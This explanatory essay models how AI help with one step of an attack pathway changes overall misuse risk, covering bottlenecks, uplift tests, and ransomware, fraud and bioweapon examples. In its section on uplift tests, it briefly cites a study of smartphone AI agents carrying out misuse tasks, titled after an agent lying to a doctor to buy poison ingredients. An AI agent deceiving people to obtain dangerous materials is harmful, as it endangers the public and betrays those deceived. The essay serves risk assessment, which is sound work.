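# Shifting Bottlenecks: What Happens to Misuse Risk When AI Makes One Step Easier

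## Harm pathways, bottlenecks and the theory of constraints

Causing serious harm on purpose usually takes several steps. A *harm pathway* is the sequence of steps an actor must complete, from intention to damage, for one kind of attack. Researchers who study the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning its deliberate use to injure or rob people, often break an attack into these steps and estimate how much AI helps with each. AI tends to help more with some steps than others. A chatbot, for example, may draft a convincing letter in seconds but be of little use for the steps that follow. Experts who agree about the individual steps still disagree about how much this uneven help raises the overall risk.

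Email fraud is an everyday example. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a study of how AI is likely to change the number of cyberattacks, describes a common version in which criminals choose which employees of a company to target, research each one and write them a tailored message. If an employee is deceived, the criminals get a password that lets them into an internal system. From there they try to reach a bank account or insert forged payment details into a genuine request. Then they have to launder the money. If they complete every step except the laundering, they have taken most of the risks but cannot safely spend the money.

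Some of these steps hold the gang back more than others. The Institute's analysts judged that finding targets and writing to them limits attackers, while setting up the computers behind an attack does not. Those first two steps take fresh work for every victim. A *bottleneck*, or binding constraint, is the step that currently limits the whole pathway, so easing any other step barely changes the outcome. *Relief* is any change that makes a step faster, cheaper, more likely to succeed or open to more people. AI is one source of relief, and a black market in stolen passwords is another.

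### Goldratt's theory of constraints

The best-known account of bottlenecks comes from factory management. Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist by training who ran a production-scheduling software company, set out his ideas in *The Goal* (1984), a novel he wrote with Jeff Cox. It follows Alex Rogo, a plant manager with three months to rescue a failing factory. On a hike, Rogo notices that the slowest boy sets the pace for the whole troop. Back at the plant, he finds that two machines, an automated machine tool called the NCX-10 and a heat-treatment furnace, limit output in the same way. Unfinished parts pile up in front of both, while most of the other equipment has spare capacity.

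Rogo's adviser, Jonah, then tells him that "an hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost for the entire system." The plant's accountants put the cost of an hour on the NCX-10 at $32.50, but the plant can ship no more than this machine lets through. The whole plant costs about $1.6 million a month to run, and the NCX-10 is available for 585 hours a month, so the true cost of each idle hour is $2,735.

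By the same reasoning, improving any step other than the bottleneck is nearly worthless. *The Goal*, a set of teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives an example in which three departments in a row can handle 100, 75 and 110 units a week. The line therefore ships 75 units a week, and each earns $100. Spending $100,000 to raise the middle department's capacity by 25 units brings in an extra $2,500 a week, or $130,000 a year, and pays for itself in eight or nine months. Spending that money on the third department would earn nothing extra, because it already has spare capacity. Raising the middle department's capacity beyond 100 units would also earn nothing extra, because the first department can handle only 100.

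Goldratt (1996), in *My Saga to Improve Production*, recalled that many readers found all this to be common sense and still failed to apply it. Some told him that "our bottlenecks are constantly moving." He decided that he had given them examples where they needed a procedure, and he later worked out five "focusing steps," which he added to the novel's second edition. With the novel's own illustrations, they run as follows:

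1. Identify the system's bottleneck. In Rogo's plant this meant the furnace and the NCX-10.
2. Decide how to exploit it, which means getting the most from the capacity already there. Rogo's staff stop leaving the machines idle over lunch, and they inspect parts beforehand so that the bottleneck never works on defective ones.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision. Other machines put the bottleneck's parts first, even if this leaves some workers with nothing to do.
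4. Elevate the bottleneck by adding capacity. The plant brings an old machine back into service.
5. If an earlier step has broken the bottleneck, go back to step 1 and find the new one.

The fifth step is the important one for misuse risk. Rogo's constraint moves from the two machines to the way the plant releases materials, and then to a shortage of customers. According to Goldratt, the same thing happened in real factories. Some of his most successful clients improved production until the constraint moved from the factory floor to somewhere else in the company, for instance to a bad policy. Further improvements in production then added no output and only created spare workers, whom managers laid off at the next downturn, and some of the plants closed.

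Later versions of the fifth step in the theory of constraints (TOC) include a warning against inertia. Pretorius, in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps*, takes this to mean that once a constraint has gone, managers should question every rule they made to suit it. Much the same warning applies to risk assessment, because a safety argument that rests on the difficulty of one step goes out of date when that step becomes easy.

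Trietsch, an operations researcher, disputes Goldratt's larger claims. He grants that the five steps have an impressive track record as a way of focusing effort but denies that they amount to a theory. Even if they are only a good rule of thumb for where to look, they are useful for thinking about attacks.

### From the factory to the risk assessment

A factory manager who wants more output uses the theory to decide where to spend money. A risk assessor uses it to work out whether AI's improvement of one step has increased the output, which here is harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides harm into the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does, and compares the result with what would happen without AI.

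Suppose that AI starts writing the fraudsters' emails. If writing was what limited them, they can now approach many more people, and losses rise until something else becomes the limit, perhaps the supply of worthwhile victims or the number of people willing to move dirty money. If laundering was already the bottleneck, better emails mostly add to the stolen money waiting to be laundered. The assessor therefore needs to know where the bottleneck was, whether AI eased it, and how much more harm is possible before the next one takes effect. The answers also depend on the *actor tier*, a class of attacker defined by skill and resources, such as novice, trained scientist or state team. A step that stops a novice may be routine for a state team.

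Goldratt himself gave a reason to be careful about comparing attacks to factories. In *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, an article on production methods, Goldratt (2009) argued that every application of an idea rests on assumptions about its surroundings, some of them hidden, and that nobody should expect it to work where those assumptions fail. His example was Hitachi Tool Engineering, which tried repeatedly to adopt Toyota's production system and had to abandon the attempt each time because its performance got worse. Attacks differ from assembly lines in at least three ways that matter for the comparison.

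Attackers can choose their route, whereas a factory part that needs heat treatment has to go through a furnace. A criminal who cannot trick anyone out of a password can look for a flaw in the company's software instead. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, either way in is enough. Factories have some choice too, though less, since Jonah also asks whether outside firms could take over some of the furnace's work. Still, an assessor who finds one route blocked has learned little about the pathway until somebody has checked the others.

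Harm pathways also differ from production lines in that defenders respond to attacks. A wave of fraud, for example, leads companies to train their staff and the police to pay attention. The Golden Gate Institute calls this a "thermostatic effect", in which a rise in attacks sets off a reaction that brings the number back down. This reaction can cap the harm even when every step in the pathway has become easy. But it can come late, and the Institute's analysts expect prosecutors to step up their efforts against this kind of fraud only if the problem gets much worse.

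The last difference is chance. Factory output is a steady flow, and a machine with spare capacity doesn't slow it. A step in an attack often either works or fails, and one that fails a third of the time ruins a third of the attempts that reach it, even if a harder step comes later. Improving that step therefore helps the attacker, even though it isn't the bottleneck. Chance causes trouble even in Rogo's plant. Late in the novel, a rush of orders uses up the slack that used to absorb ordinary breakdowns, so breakdowns at other machines leave the old bottlenecks short of work. His staff at first think new bottlenecks are appearing all over the factory. The factory comparison probably fits email fraud fairly well, since a gang makes thousands of attempts and the luck averages out. It fits less well for an attack that someone may try only once.

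### Uplift, and why most tests cover a single step

*Uplift* is how much better actors do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. If a search engine would have given a fraudster the same advice, the chatbot's version provides no uplift, even if it looks alarming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes safety evaluations for rarely making this comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

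A *per-step assessment* is a test or estimate of how much AI helps with one step. The Virology Capabilities Test is a typical example. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists about the know-how needed for laboratory work. Developers can run the test automatically on every new model and compare the scores, but it poorly reflects a real attempt, in which people make mistakes and try again.

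In a *whole-pathway test*, people or AI agents must complete all the steps, or a harmless stand-in for them, in order. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate smartphones, includes a whole-pathway test and two simpler ones. In the simplest, the model sees the phone's home screen and predicts a single action. In the second, it sees recorded screenshots one at a time and passes only if it predicts every action correctly. In the full test, the agent carries out the misuse task on a phone from beginning to end. The researchers found full runs costly and hard to scale, so they used the recorded version as a substitute.

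Developers mostly test single steps, most obviously because of cost, which matters even more when the subjects are people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tabulates earlier trials with human participants. Two trials in working laboratories had eight and ten participants, against 100 in an OpenAI trial that compared GPT-4 and web access with web access alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and then recommended describing closely how AI changes what people do, instead of aiming for statistical power. Trials with people are also hard to control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that members of the group without AI can use a commercial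 chatbot after hours. A trial of a whole pathway takes longer, so they have more opportunities to do this.

Many full tests would be unsafe or illegal, whatever the budget. Carrying an email fraud through to the end is a crime, and a team that made a dangerous pathogen to see whether AI helped would create the danger it set out to measure. Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks of similar difficulty, or they stop partway. Meta acknowledges stopping partway in its safety framework, which is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its test scenarios cover "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway," and if a model enabled that part, Meta would draw up further scenarios to find out whether other barriers remained. Even the longest tests leave something out. Anterola and colleagues use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the best public measure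 they could find, but every AI agent starts with the same fixed way into the network.

Most of the evidence about AI and misuse concerns single steps, and analysts draw three conclusions from it. Some think that when AI eases one step, another becomes the bottleneck, and the overall risk changes little. Others think that gains multiply, so that help at one step raises the value of help at all the others, and modest improvements combine into a large one. A third group thinks that the remaining barriers are weaker than they look, because attackers can go around them, pay to get past them, or get AI's help with them too.

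## How the structure of a pathway decides what easing one step is worth

These conclusions differ partly because people have different arithmetic in mind. Depending on how the steps of a pathway combine, a tenfold improvement at one step can leave the pathway's output unchanged, double it or multiply it by ten. In a hypothetical four-step pathway, all four steps must succeed, which engineers call an *AND structure*, and AI makes step 2 ten times better. That could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own model: attackers can perform the step ten times as often, finish it in a tenth of the time, or succeed at it in ten times as large a share of their tries.

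| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole pathway | After easing step 2 tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (attempts a year) | 100 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Time (weeks) | 2 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 36 | 18 |
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

Step 2 is the worst step in every row. Making it ten times easier only doubles the number of attempts and halves the time, but raises the chance of success tenfold.

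### Capacity: the smallest figure sets the output

Goldratt's factory follows the capacity model. Each step can handle a certain number of attempts a year, and the step with the lowest capacity limits how many the attackers complete. Here that is step 2, which can handle 10. When AI raises step 2 to 100, the attackers complete 20, because step 4 can handle only 20. Most of the increase has no effect, since raising step 2 to 20 would have produced the same result.

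In *Constraint Migration*, Phetmanee (2026) turned this reasoning into a set of theorems. The paper is about teams that defend computer networks, but its proofs hold for any set of capacities. Output rises if and only if every bottleneck improves, which matters when two steps share the lowest capacity. If step 4 could also handle only 10 attempts a year, easing step 2 alone would not raise the attackers' output. Another theorem is that output can never exceed the smallest capacity among the steps AI cannot speed up at all, which in a defense team are the decisions reserved for people. If step 3 were physical work that AI could not help with, the attackers would be limited to 40 attempts a year however good the software became.

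The same paper compares attackers with defenders by how much each side's total output grows. A company that detects intrusions faster therefore gains nothing if its investigators were already behind, while a gang that has eased its own bottleneck pulls ahead. Phetmanee acknowledges that the model leaves out chance, queues and rework, and that the results hold only if the slowest step sets total output.

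### Time: the durations add up

In the time model, one team works through the steps in turn and the weeks add up to 36. AI cuts step 2 from 20 weeks to 2, so the total falls to 18 and the team is twice as fast. Computer scientists call the rule behind this Amdahl's law, after the argument about adding processors to a computer that Amdahl (1967) made in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. If the improved part takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

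overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Step 2 takes 20 of the 36 weeks, so *p* is about 0.56, and with *s* equal to 10 the speedup is 2. Even if step 2 took no time, the other steps would still take 16 weeks, so the speedup cannot exceed 36/16, or 2.25. Making step 2 a hundred times faster would raise the speedup only to 2.22.

The ceiling is lower still when the improved step was already short. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on computer chip design, describes a stage that becomes 20 times faster while the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Amdahl's law gives that result for a stage that originally took a fifth of the project's time.

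Wang also points out that real steps overlap, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence, or critical path. Overlap makes the time model behave more like the capacity model. If the attackers could do step 4 during step 2, the pathway would take 26 weeks. Easing step 2 tenfold would then cut the total to 16 weeks, a speedup of only about 1.6, because step 4 would still take 10 weeks.

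Saving attackers time increases harm only if they use it, for example to start another attempt or to strike before the victim repairs a weakness. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that AI can speed up slow tasks such as finding flaws in software, but would struggle to speed up data transfers, which are already fast. Attackers may also go slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can add delays, for instance by requiring a person to approve the deletion of important files.

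### Probability: the success rates multiply

In the probability model, each step works or fails, and the attempt succeeds only if all four work. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.009, about 1 in 111. If AI makes step 2 certain to work, the chance rises to 0.09, about 1 in 11. Making step 2 ten times as likely to work makes the whole attempt ten times as likely to succeed, even though step 4 still fails four times out of five.

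The same holds for every step. Doubling the success rate of step 2, 3 or 4 doubles the overall chance, whichever of them was hardest. In this model, no step limits the others as a factory's bottleneck does. The steps differ only in how much they can improve. *Headroom* is the largest factor by which improving one step could raise overall success, and it equals 1 divided by that step's current success rate. The headrooms of steps 1 to 4 are about 1.1, 10, 2 and 5. In a pathway like this one, "bottleneck" can only mean the step with the most headroom.

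Once AI has made step 2 certain, that step's headroom falls to 1. Step 4 now has the most headroom, at 5, followed by step 3 at 2. This resembles the bottleneck moving from step 2 to step 4 in the capacity model. But in that model, improving step 4 was worthless until step 2 had improved, whereas in the probability model it was worth a factor of five from the start.

People describing improvements should say whether they mean ratios or percentage points. Adding ten points at step 1, from 0.9 to 1.0, raises overall success by a ninth, while adding ten points at step 2, from 0.1 to 0.2, doubles it. Improving any step by the same ratio has the same effect on overall success, but the same gain in points has the largest effect at the weakest step. A test result given in points is therefore hard to interpret until it is divided by the starting rate.

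Risk modelers already use headroom, though not under that name. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked experts how AI would change each step. One model alone required 50 estimates from each expert. To save work, the team left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, where the headroom is at most 1.18. That is reasonable for a single step, but headrooms multiply, so leaving out five steps at 85% would miss a possible combined gain of 2.25.

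A tenfold increase can also leave the chance of success small. The invented attack still fails 91% of the time after AI has made step 2 certain. Anterola and colleagues write that in biology very large help with the stages that depend on information "may not substantially raise" the chance of success while the physical stages remain very hard, and under their proposed biological threshold, only help at the hard stages counts. They are right about the absolute chance. But their formula multiplies the success rates of the stages, so doubling the success rate of planning would double the overall chance, no matter how hard the laboratory work was. Help with planning stops mattering when planning already succeeds nearly every time. How reassuring a low chance is after a tenfold rise depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

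### Easing two steps at once

AI rarely eases just one step, and the models differ even more when two steps are eased together. *Compounding* occurs when easing one step raises overall risk by more than that step's own improvement, or increases the effect of easing other steps.

In the capacity model, raising step 4 from 20 attempts to 100 gains nothing on its own, because step 2 still allows only 10. Raising step 2 alone to 100 doubles output to 20. Raising both to 100 quadruples output to 40, where step 3 becomes the limit. So raising step 4, which gains nothing by itself, doubles output once step 2 has been raised.

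The time model shows a milder version of this. Making step 4 ten times faster always saves nine weeks, which is a quarter of the original 36. Once AI has shortened step 2, only 18 weeks remain, so the same saving cuts the remaining time in half. Together, the two improvements make the team four times as fast.

In the probability model, tripling the probability of success at each of two steps raises the overall probability ninefold. If step 2 goes from 0.1 to 0.3 and step 4 from 0.2 to 0.6, overall success rises from 0.009 to 0.081, while either change alone would raise it to 0.027. Economists study a similar effect in O-ring models of production, and Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use a closely related model to explain why firms give AI whole runs of neighboring steps.

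This affects what testing the steps separately can show. In the probability model, an evaluator who finds a threefold gain at each of two steps can multiply them to get the correct combined gain, provided that the gain at one step does not depend on the other. In the capacity model, the separate tests would show no change from easing step 4 and a doubling from easing step 2, and the evaluator could not multiply or add those results to get the fourfold gain from easing both. The evaluator would have to know the capacity of every step.

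### Several ways to get past the same step

So far each step has had only one way through. An *OR structure* is an arrangement in which any one of several routes is enough. If attackers can try all the routes, and the routes fail independently, the stage fails only when every one of them fails:

chance of passing the stage = 1 − (failure rate of route A × failure rate of route B × …).

If a stage has two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If AI raises one route's chance to 80%, the stage's chance rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 82%. That route is now eight times as likely to work, and the stage is about 4.3 times as likely to succeed. If defenders then closed the other route, the stage would still succeed 80% of the time. Closing the improved route instead would reduce that to 10%.

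An assessor therefore has to look at every route through a stage, not only the best one that a defender has to watch, since AI can open up the stage by improving any of them. Anterola and colleagues split a biological attack into six stages and treat two of them, acquisition and delivery, as OR stages because an attacker could substitute one route for another. An analyst who gave either stage the success rate of a single route would understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues add that experts still dispute whether enough substitutes exist, and that the answer probably depends on the actor tier.

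Attackers cannot always try every route, though, because a failed attempt may alert the victim or use up the money. Murray and colleagues therefore add a third arrangement to AND and OR, called CHOICE, in which any route is enough but the attacker can try only one. Suppose the attacker always picks the better route. In the example above, the stage then goes from 0.1 to 0.8, the full eightfold gain, because the old second route added nothing to the starting figure. If instead one route already works 80% of the time and AI raises the other from 0.1 to 0.4, the attacker keeps using the first and the stage stays at 0.8. If the attacker could try both routes, the stage would improve a little, from 0.82 to 0.88.

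Retrying a step is also a kind of OR structure. Step 2 works one time in ten, but an attacker who could make ten independent tries would get past it 65% of the time. Its headroom would then be about 1.5 instead of 10, and AI that made it work on the first try would mainly save time and materials. This applies to a laboratory procedure that someone can repeat in private, but much less to a purchase that triggers a call to the police if it goes wrong. Published success rates often omit the number of tries allowed, which is needed to calculate the headroom.

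The independence assumption is also questionable. A company security team alert enough to block one route will probably block the other, so having two routes helps an attacker less than the formula implies.

### From a success rate to expected harm

A success rate by itself does not give the amount of harm. To get that, Anterola and colleagues multiply their three terms for each pathway:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

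They then add up the difference AI makes across all pathways. To get the chance of success, they multiply the success rates for each stage, using the OR formula where there are several routes. If AI doubled the number of attempts and tripled their success rate, expected harm would rise sixfold.

They apply the formula to ransomware attacks on large companies. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, half of which would succeed and cause $4 million of harm each, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that the public has access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. This adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, causing another $12 billion of harm. All these numbers are illustrative, and the researchers chose the baseline figures so that their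 ten pathways would add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime.

The 60% success rate applies only to the 5,000 new attempts. If the attackers behind the original 50,000 also used the model and did equally well, harm would rise by another $20 billion, more than the new attempts add. Whether AI mostly brings in new attackers or helps existing ones can matter more than the exact success rate.

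Attackers drawn in by AI may also succeed much less often than existing ones. For attacks that use previously unknown software flaws against well-defended organizations, Anterola and colleagues assume that existing attackers succeed 20% of the time and new ones 1%. They expect AI to tempt less skilled people into trying.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps in a pathway gives the exact overall rate only if each rate is the one among attackers who have passed all the earlier steps. For example, suppose a pathway has two steps, and half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% at each step, which suggests an overall rate of 25%. The true rate is 41%, because 90% of the attackers who reach the second step are skilled.

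If AI makes the first step certain for everyone, overall success rises from 41% to 50%, rather than doubling as the averages suggest, because most of the people AI helps past the first step fail at the next. Headroom is therefore an upper limit, and calculating it from averages over a mixed group of attackers can badly overstate AI's effect. The solution is to calculate the rates separately for each actor tier. Anterola and colleagues do this in their biological model, but their cyber model omits both the tiers and the link between stages.

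The researchers list success rates for the stages of several kinds of cyberattack. For an attack that takes over a company's network, they borrow the rates from Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against small companies. The stages include initial access (0.60), execution (0.50), lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others (0.65), and exfiltration, or getting the data out (0.85). Multiplied together with the rates for the remaining stages, these give an overall success rate of 0.084. The researchers mark lateral movement and exfiltration as the bottlenecks because AI agents got stuck there in the simulated 32-step attack, which is a different attack from the one the rates describe. By those rates, making both bottleneck stages certain would raise overall success only to about 0.15, whereas making initial access and execution certain would raise it to about 0.28.

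The total of 0.084 is also hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 full runs. Anterola and colleagues treat 0.084 and 0.60 as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of the gap probably arises because the simulation gives the agent a fixed way in, so it skips the first stage. But removing that stage raises the product only to 0.14, so most of the gap must have another cause. Their harm totals use the measured 0.60, which seems the better choice for this simulated network but is weaker evidence about real companies.

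### Which real constraints fit which model

Expected harm combines all of these models, because different constraints affect different terms. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides a cyberattack into three quantities (the number of actors, their attempts per year and the damage) and three probabilities, each of getting past a step. Capacity and time mostly determine the number of attempts, while know-how and defenses mostly determine the probabilities.

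Quantities are harder to estimate precisely than probabilities because they aren't capped at 1. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about AI's effect on one type of ransomware attack, the experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Most of the uncertainty about AI's effect may therefore lie outside the steps that evaluators test.

The same obstacle can be modelled as reducing either the number of attempts or their success rate. Murray and colleagues sometimes assume that preparation, such as gathering information about a victim, always succeeds, and they don't count the attempts of people who fail at it. In these cases, AI that makes preparation easier raises the number of attacks in their model but not the success rate, so anyone who looked only at the success rate would miss the effect.

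To see which model fits, it helps to ask what the difficulty of a step consists of. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for bottlenecks by asking what each stage costs an attacker in time, effort, knowledge and scalability. These costs correspond roughly to the models:

- The capacity model suits work that someone has to repeat for every victim with a limited supply of people, equipment or accounts. Money laundering for a busy fraud gang is an example.
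- The time model suits one team carrying out a single long project, especially if it has a deadline, such as the day when a software company repairs a flaw.
- The probability model suits steps that an attacker may simply fail at, either from lack of skill or because a check catches them, and that they cannot easily repeat.
- The OR formula suits any stage that has real substitutes, such as the two ways into a company's network.

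Many steps fall between these types. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) describes jobs with a formula from economics in which one number sets how far skill at one task can make up for weakness at another. If skill at one task cannot make up for weakness at another at all, the formula becomes the minimum used in the capacity model. At an intermediate value it becomes a product, and when strength at one task can fully make up for weakness at another, the contributions add. A fraudster's tasks probably lie in the middle, since a very convincing letter can partly make up for poor research on the victim but not for having no way to launder the money.

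The scale of the attack also matters. If AI made step 2 of the invented pathway ten times better in every respect, a busy gang limited by step 4's capacity might only double its output, while the chance of success for someone planning a single attack would rise from 1 in 111 to 1 in 11.

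## The view that the next barrier holds

Many analysts expect AI's help with single steps to change the overall risk very little. Most of them reason as in the capacity model, where the tightest step sets the output. They also claim that AI can do little about most of the steps that limit attackers today, and that victims and governments react when attacks increase.

### Why attackers don't attack more

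The Golden Gate Institute's analysts ask why, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of a certain kind every week, they don't carry out 2,000. They suggest two possible limits. One is a *rate-limiting step*, which gets steeply harder the more attackers do it. A gang that emails a company's staff, for instance, soon runs out of employees who are easy to identify and fool. The other is a thermostatic effect, the reaction that a rise in attacks provokes.

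A rate-limiting step differs a little from the machines in Goldratt's factory, because attackers can usually do somewhat more of it at a rising cost. In an invented example, a gang finds only 10% more victims each time it doubles its search effort. If AI makes the search eight times cheaper, the gang can double its effort three times for the same money and find 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, times as many victims.

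*The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes the reactions that hold attackers back. If one employee reports a scam email, the company may block the rest. Attackers use secret software flaws sparingly, because defenders who detect an attack may fix the flaw. Some criminals fear prosecution, and one ransomware gang apologized after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Governments hold back partly because their own systems are vulnerable, which a member of the Institute's expert panel called the "glass house" effect. Another panelist said that governments can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, and that they are limited by how much intelligence they have about their targets.

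The analysts conclude that an advance in AI will greatly increase a given kind of attack if it meets three conditions. It must help with every rate-limiting step, no important thermostatic effect can be close, and it must help attackers more than defenders. The first condition is hard to meet. For email attacks that spread through a company's network, the analysts count three bottlenecks besides finding targets and writing to them: moving between machines, gaining higher access rights and extracting the valuable data.

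Their analysis of denial-of-service attacks shows how the same technology can lead to different forecasts. In these attacks, criminals knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from a network of hijacked computers. The simpler kind relies on a large volume of generic traffic. It is limited by how many computers are easy to hijack and how many profitable targets lack protection. The analysts think AI will not change either number much, and they expect only marginal growth. In the other kind, the traffic imitates real visitors, for example by filling in forms, and attackers have to tailor it to each website. Language models can do much of that work, so the analysts expect these attacks to increase.

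However, AI may be able to loosen both limits on the simpler kind. The analysts themselves note that language models may help attackers find and exploit flaws in the computers they want to hijack, which would make more of those computers easy to hijack. The supply of worthwhile targets can also grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organizations that spend little on security because they assume attackers have too little reason to bother with them, an assumption that stops being safe as attacks get cheaper.

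The Institute's forecasts are also dated. They appear in *AI and Cybersecurity*, which the Golden Gate Institute for AI describes as an early, partial draft, and the least capable AI the report considers is GPT-4. The analysts thought a large rise in network-wide attacks might have to wait for AI that matched human experts at most everyday tasks. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has completed most of its full runs of the simulated 32-step attack, which includes moving between machines. The third condition may also hold, since the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favor attackers in the near term. The Institute's model is still useful for working out what to check, but its early answers about which steps AI can't help with are no longer reliable.

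### The case of the money mules

A dispute about bank fraud from before chatbots illustrates the kind of evidence that can support this view. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011), who both worked at Microsoft Research, argued that the supply of stolen passwords did not limit theft from American consumers' bank accounts.

Their argument starts with a federal rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50. Banks must refund the rest, and they can afford to because they can usually reverse the transfer. A thief with a password can therefore see the money but can't easily keep it. So thieves recruit *money mules*, people who receive stolen money and send it on in a way that no bank can reverse. Many mules believe they have a real job.

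Suppose a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the victim reports the theft, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has now lost $8,100, the same amount the thief gained. In effect, the thief used the victim's password to steal from the mule.

The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and reported that most handled a single transfer. If so, thieves need about one mule per theft. Stolen passwords were far more plentiful than mules. Researchers watching one network of infected computers found 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Florêncio and Herley compared this to a lake draining through a narrow pipe, and suggested that reducing the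 flow into the lake might not reduce the harm at all. By the same logic, if AI had helped thieves steal twice as many passwords, fraud would hardly have increased.

Their best evidence is thieves' choice of targets, described in an earlier paper, Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010). In 2007, 40% of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up their passwords, targeted PayPal. The four largest American investment firms together drew less than 1% of phishing attacks. One of them, Fidelity, managed about a hundred times as much money as passed through PayPal in a year, and its login was no harder to get past. Thieves apparently chose PayPal because they could get the money out. It existed to let strangers pay each other, whereas Fidelity held savings that customers seldom moved.

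Prices on criminal markets are weaker evidence and do little to show that mules were scarce. Sellers offered stolen credentials for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, and Florêncio and Herley reasoned that nobody would sell so cheaply if emptying an account were easy. But they also warned that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale, and that many sellers were cheats. In earlier work, they had blamed the low prices on this cheating.

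Even if Cisco's ratio was a hundred times too high, there would still have been a hundred stolen credentials for every mule, so we can be fairly confident that passwords weren't the bottleneck. It is less clear that mules were, because Florêncio and Herley also suggested that banks' fraud detection might have been the bottleneck, and most of their evidence fits either explanation.

The conclusion also covers only consumers. As evidence that banks can recover stolen money, the paper lists five thefts from organizations, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken. Krebs, whose reporting supplied those cases, objected that many small and medium-sized businesses, which the $50 rule does not protect, had suffered serious losses. The blogger jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, agreed that the paper had cited the transfers that banks reversed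 and left out those they could not reverse. He still thought the paper was right that getting money out was difficult and that mules were critical.

The supply of mules wasn't fixed either. SecurityWeek reported that some gangs flew accomplices into the United States to open accounts. Recruiting a mule usually means persuading a stranger with a plausible story, which language models do well. So even if mules were the next barrier, AI could have lowered it too.

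### Biological weapons

Thermostatic effects can hold down the weekly number of ransomware attacks, but a reaction that follows a catastrophic first biological attack comes too late. Analysts who expect AI to make little difference to biological weapons therefore base that view mostly on how hard the weapons are to make and how few people want them.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is the main historical account. She studied the bioweapons programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and found that results rarely matched the investment. She attributes this largely to the difficulty of managing *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. An organization has to build up this knowledge, share it between teams and keep it when people leave, and secrecy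 makes all of these harder.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a later essay by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan. The factory received detailed instructions and samples from the Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work alongside the factory's staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

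She treats AI's advice as another set of written instructions. Beginners can't tell which parts are wrong, and even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to carry out the work or adapt it to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better but still have to test it in the laboratory. She also argues that fitting the stages together, from production and scale-up to dissemination, is a separate challenge. If so, AI could help with several individual stages and the program could still stall.

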